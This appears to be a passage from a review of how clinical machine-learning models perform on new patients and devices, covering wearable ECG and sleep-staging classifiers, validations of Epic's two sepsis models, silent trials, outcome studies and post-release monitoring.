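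Researchers have tested classifiers for weak pumping of the heart's left ventricle on both hospital ECGs and patients' own recordings. El-Medany and colleagues describe one team that used a single lead from hospital ECGs and reached an AUROC of 0.929 at an outside hospital. Another team used ECGs that 755 patients recorded on smartwatches and reached 0.934. A third asked patients to record themselves outside the clinic and reached 0.885, but only 16 of the 421 participants had the condition, so the confidence interval is wide (0.823 to 0.946). For this condition, the change of device seems to have reduced AUROC only slightly.

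A network trained on single-lead versions of more than 3 million hospital ECGs had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for several rhythm disorders on 24,808 recordings from a portable device. Hospital models transferred less well when Coppola and colleagues ran them on handheld and patch recordings. The difference may lie in the training, because most of the models they tested expected 12 leads.

Even on the right device, a classifier with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. In the 755 smartwatch patients, 22% to 23% of positive results were correct. A meta-analysis of smartwatch tests for atrial fibrillation found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%. If 20 of 1,000 wearers have atrial fibrillation, a watch with this accuracy would detect about 17 of them and raise about 59 false alarms.

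### Pulse signals from the wrist

Constantin, Aguet and colleagues extended SleepPPG-Net from fingertip sensors to wearables in *PPG-Based Sleep Staging Using SleepPPGNet* (2024). *Unobtrusive Long-term Sleep Staging using Photoplethysmography-based Wearables* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.68 and an accuracy of 78% for a model extended in this way, on wrist devices from CSEM, a Swiss research centre. Accuracy dropped by 10% in patients with irregular heart rhythms, a group that was rare or missing in Attia and colleagues' cohorts.

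The later study *Towards Long-Term Sleep Staging via Wearable Reflective Photoplethysmography* (Constantin, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) took a model trained on public datasets and tested it on 68 nights of wrist PPG recorded alongside polysomnography. Kappa was again 0.68. This compares well with SleepPPG-Net's scores of 0.48 to 0.72 on outside cohorts without adaptation, even though both the sensor and the cohort had changed.

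They also ran the model on 493 recordings of 24 hours each from 170 people. That is too much polysomnography for technicians to score, so they compared the model's sleep and wake labels with those of another neural network, which reads wrist movement. Kappa was 0.80, higher than the 0.71 for sleep and wake against polysomnography, although accuracy was lower (92.5% against 94.1%). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which these figures imply was about 0.63 over 24 hours and 0.80 overnight, when people are awake for little of the time. The kappa of 0.80 also measures agreement between two models, which may share errors, for instance when someone lies still while awake.

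Another smartwatch gave much worse results. The DREAMT dataset has one night each from 100 people who wore a research-grade watch during polysomnography. SleepPPG-Net had a kappa of only 0.426 on it, even after further training on the same dataset and with three classes, which should be easier than four. Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, cite this figure as evidence that moving from laboratory to wearable signals is hard. The patients and the amount of training data also changed, so the watch may not fully explain the worse results.

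*WatchSleepNet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a network for wrist signals that uses only the intervals between heartbeats. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a kappa of 0.684, but the laboratory's page gives 0.554. Davidson and colleagues cite 0.553, so the lower figure seems to have circulated as the result. Until someone explains the difference, developers should not rely on the higher figure.

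Another problem with consumer devices is that their classifiers change after people buy them. Google's *Updated sleep tracking algorithms and performance for the family* (2026) reports that new software for Fitbit and Pixel watches raised the average four-stage kappa from 0.47 to 0.63. An independent test of the old software is therefore weak evidence of how well the new software performs, even on the same watch.

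### Ten nights at home

Davidson and colleagues tested sleep staging in people undergoing treatment at home. They recruited 17 people with insomnia and depressive symptoms who were about to start sleep restriction therapy, which limits time in bed. They monitored each participant for ten nights, one of which was only for getting used to the equipment. Participants wore a chest patch with an ECG and a movement sensor, and a small EEG device with one electrode on the forehead. One expert scored the sleep stages from the EEG. Participants wore no pulse sensor, so the study tests wearable sleep staging in general but not PPG.

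The classifier was Carter and Tarassenko's wav2sleep, trained on over 10,000 laboratory and home polysomnographies. It can work from the ECG alone, but Davidson and colleagues also gave it a breathing signal derived from chest movement. They first ran the network unchanged. They then used transfer learning, training it further on ten participants, using two more to decide when to stop, and testing it on the remaining one. They repeated this for every participant. The table gives the results with both signals. With the ECG alone, kappa was 0.542 for the unchanged network and 0.655 after transfer learning.

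| | Unadapted | After transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, four stages | 0.554 | 0.679 |
| Accuracy | 68.0% | 77.1% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy between people | 11.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Share of deep sleep recognised | 40% | 75% |

On polysomnography signals, the same network had reached a kappa of 0.78. Much of the drop in agreement at home probably came from the labels. Slow waves have a higher amplitude at the forehead than at the central scalp, where technicians had scored the training data, so more windows passed the amplitude threshold for deep sleep. The expert labelled 35% of the home windows as deep sleep, compared with medians of 5% in MESA and 12% in CFS.

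Deep sleep also accounts for the gain from transfer learning. Better recognition of deep sleep added about 12 points of accuracy, but recognition of light sleep got worse, and overall accuracy rose by 9 points. The network had mainly learned a boundary between light and deep sleep that was specific to this electrode and this scorer. A doctor using the patch elsewhere would get the benefit only if the local definition of deep sleep matched the one the network had learned.

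The kappa of 0.679 also covers only 13 of the 17 participants, because Davidson and colleagues required good data from both devices on at least 75% of nights. Those 13 supplied 105 nights, whereas all 17 could have supplied 153 if every scored night had produced good data. Kappa leaves out missing nights, which for a clinic are failures of the system.

In one participant with complete data, the study's network tracked total sleep time as it fell at the start of therapy and later recovered, a change that a single archived night cannot show. The network did this equally well before transfer learning, so a clinic that wants only total sleep time may not need to label any nights.

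### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tested one deterioration model, Epic Systems' sepsis model, far more often than any sleep stager. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It was a logistic regression with fixed coefficients that produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each installation in effect tested the model without adaptation, though few hospitals measured the result.

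Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It detected a third of the sepsis cases.

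Part of the gap came from timing. The researchers left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had already intervened. A 2024 study of 77,000 adults at the same centre, which University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes, measured the effect directly. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* gives the figures:

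| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Before there was any sign of that suspicion, it ranked patients no better than chance. Signs of treatment appeared before patients met the sepsis criteria in 85% of cases, so a test that treats meeting the criteria as the onset of sepsis credits the model for much that doctors already knew. This advantage can carry over to every new hospital, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics for infected patients, so strong performance on unseen cohorts would not reveal the problem.

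Results from other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and a systematic review covered by TechTarget found an average of 0.65. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

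### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, a set of decision trees that each hospital system trains on its own records. Epic was in effect acknowledging that one set of coefficients did not suit every system. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using the scores that staff saw from the day it went live, on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. They set the alarm threshold at each system so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

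| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

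The alarm threshold differs by a factor of more than two between systems, even after local training. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or be overwhelmed by alarms.

The last row matters because the model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, and Epic advises discarding those scores. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If we count them as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan, and to between 48% and 54% at the other three systems.

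The two systems with the highest AUROCs also had the shortest stays, which suggests that many of their patients were emergency department patients who soon went home. Such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Every system had first trained the model on its own data, so the study cannot show how well the new version performs without that training.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data but staff do not see its output, so it cannot influence treatment or the labels. It must handle late blood tests and missing values as they occur. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. They trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023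 and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024.

The same model scores gave an AUROC of 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Those definitions labelled 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% of visits as sepsis, respectively. The lowest AUROC came from the definition US public health authorities use for surveillance, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore report different results for the same model on the same patients.

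Of the patients, 68% went home from the emergency department. Among those admitted, AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients under the same definition. The overall figure is correct for a hospital that wants to screen everyone who walks in, but doctors on a ward will see performance closer to 0.75. The 0.89 is also a poor comparison for the 0.63 from 2021, because that study covered only hospitalisations.

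At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model found 82% of cases a median of 3.4 hours early, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case. In Dutta and colleagues' results, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Precision rose at the same time, so this restriction probably also changed which patients were in the analysis. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless write that accuracy did not fall significantly when they kept only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

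A silent trial shows how many alarms staff would get, but not whether they would respond to them or whether responding would help patients.

### Studies that measured patient outcomes

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients before and after two San Diego emergency departments switched on a sepsis alert called COMPOSER. The alert went to nurses, who chose a response from a list. The study covered 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before and 1,152 in the 145 days after.

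In-hospital mortality was 9.5% with the alert. A statistical model of the earlier trend, adjusted for season and severity, predicted 11.4% without it (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 points corresponds to 22 deaths avoided. Hospitals also followed the recommended sepsis treatment steps more often than expected, in 53.4% of cases compared with 48.4%.

More than half of the 1.9 points depends on the model's prediction that mortality would rise from its pre-alert level of 10.3% between December and April. Deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day, while the number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the alert led staff to recognise milder cases, mortality would have fallen without anyone being saved. Severity scores and lactate levels were the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation.

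The size of the effect is also surprising. There were about 235 alerts a month, and nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases, or roughly 620 notifications over the whole period. Even if each notification concerned a different patient with sepsis, avoiding 22 deaths would have required lowering these patients' mortality by 3.5 percentage points, nearly a third. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert may also have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison hospital without the alert.

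Evidence for other alerts is weaker or more limited. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in a five-hospital study of an alert called TREWS, which included 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates this comparison at serious risk of bias, since staff probably respond faster when patients are obviously infected and when more nurses are on shift.

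Randomised trials avoid that problem, but there are few of them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial that randomised groups of patients. In the alert group, 68% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. A trial of another algorithm found lower mortality but had only 142 patients.

### Monitoring and reporting

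A model that works at release can stop working when the patients, tests or staff change. Hospitals can monitor some of this without labels by counting alarms and tracking the share of patients without a valid score. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Accuracy is harder to track. Dutta and colleagues, with about 240 sepsis cases a week, calculated AUROC weekly and found no drift over nearly six months. A small hospital with 20 cases a month would have a standard error of about 0.05 in its monthly AUROC, so it would need many months of data to detect a loss of that size. Alarms that change treatment also distort the labels, and there is no standard solution. The evaluation of Epic's second version only partly addressed this problem, by checking that the recorded rate of sepsis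 had stayed the same after the switch.

Both 2026 evaluations of that version follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Its checklist includes results for key subgroups with confidence intervals, a comparison of the validation patients with the development patients, and any differences between hospitals that the authors examined. The guideline covers only reporting, so a study without an outside cohort can comply.

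In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should represent the intended patients, and developers should consider patients, equipment and sites when checking that test data are independent of training data. Developers should also pay attention to important subgroups and continue monitoring after release. The principles do not set a minimum number of outside cohorts or a required score.

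Subgroup tables by race and sex can also miss larger differences in performance between other groups of patients. In the silent trial, AUROC for the main definition ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 across racial groups and was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, but it differed by 0.17 between patients who went home from the emergency department and those who were admitted.

### Do scores on unseen cohorts predict results in use?

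For sepsis alerts, the two kinds of evidence can be set side by side, though seldom for the same model.

| Model | Score at other hospitals | Result in use |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | average AUROC 0.65 | more days alive and out of hospital in one small randomised trial |
| Epic, second version | AUROC 0.82–0.92 after local training | not measured |
| Sepsis Watch | AUROC 0.906–0.960 | no patient outcomes published by early 2024 |
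| COMPOSER | tested on six cohorts from two health systems | mortality 9.5%, against 11.4% expected |

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, is the best case for a link between generalisation and benefit in use. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, developed it on 515,720 patients and designed it to withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. It later seemed to help when hospital staff used it, but those hospitals belonged to its developers' own institution. Sepsis Watch, developed by Duke University's health system, has better evidence of transfer. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to another organisation's emergency departments.

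The first Epic model scored badly at most outside hospitals, but at one centre patients did better in the group whose staff received its alerts. That trial was small and others have not repeated it. The benefit is still plausible, because whether an alarm helps depends not only on its accuracy but also on whether it reaches a pharmacist or nurse who acts on it quickly, and whether doctors have already started treatment.

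Four models are too few to estimate how strongly the two are related. A very poor score in a new hospital is a good reason not to install a model there, while a good score justifies a silent trial and then a comparison with usual care. Almost no studies have examined this question for sensors worn at home. El-Medany and colleagues found little evidence that better detection by wearable ECG improves patients' health, and none of the sleep studies measured whether doctors treated patients differently because of the model.
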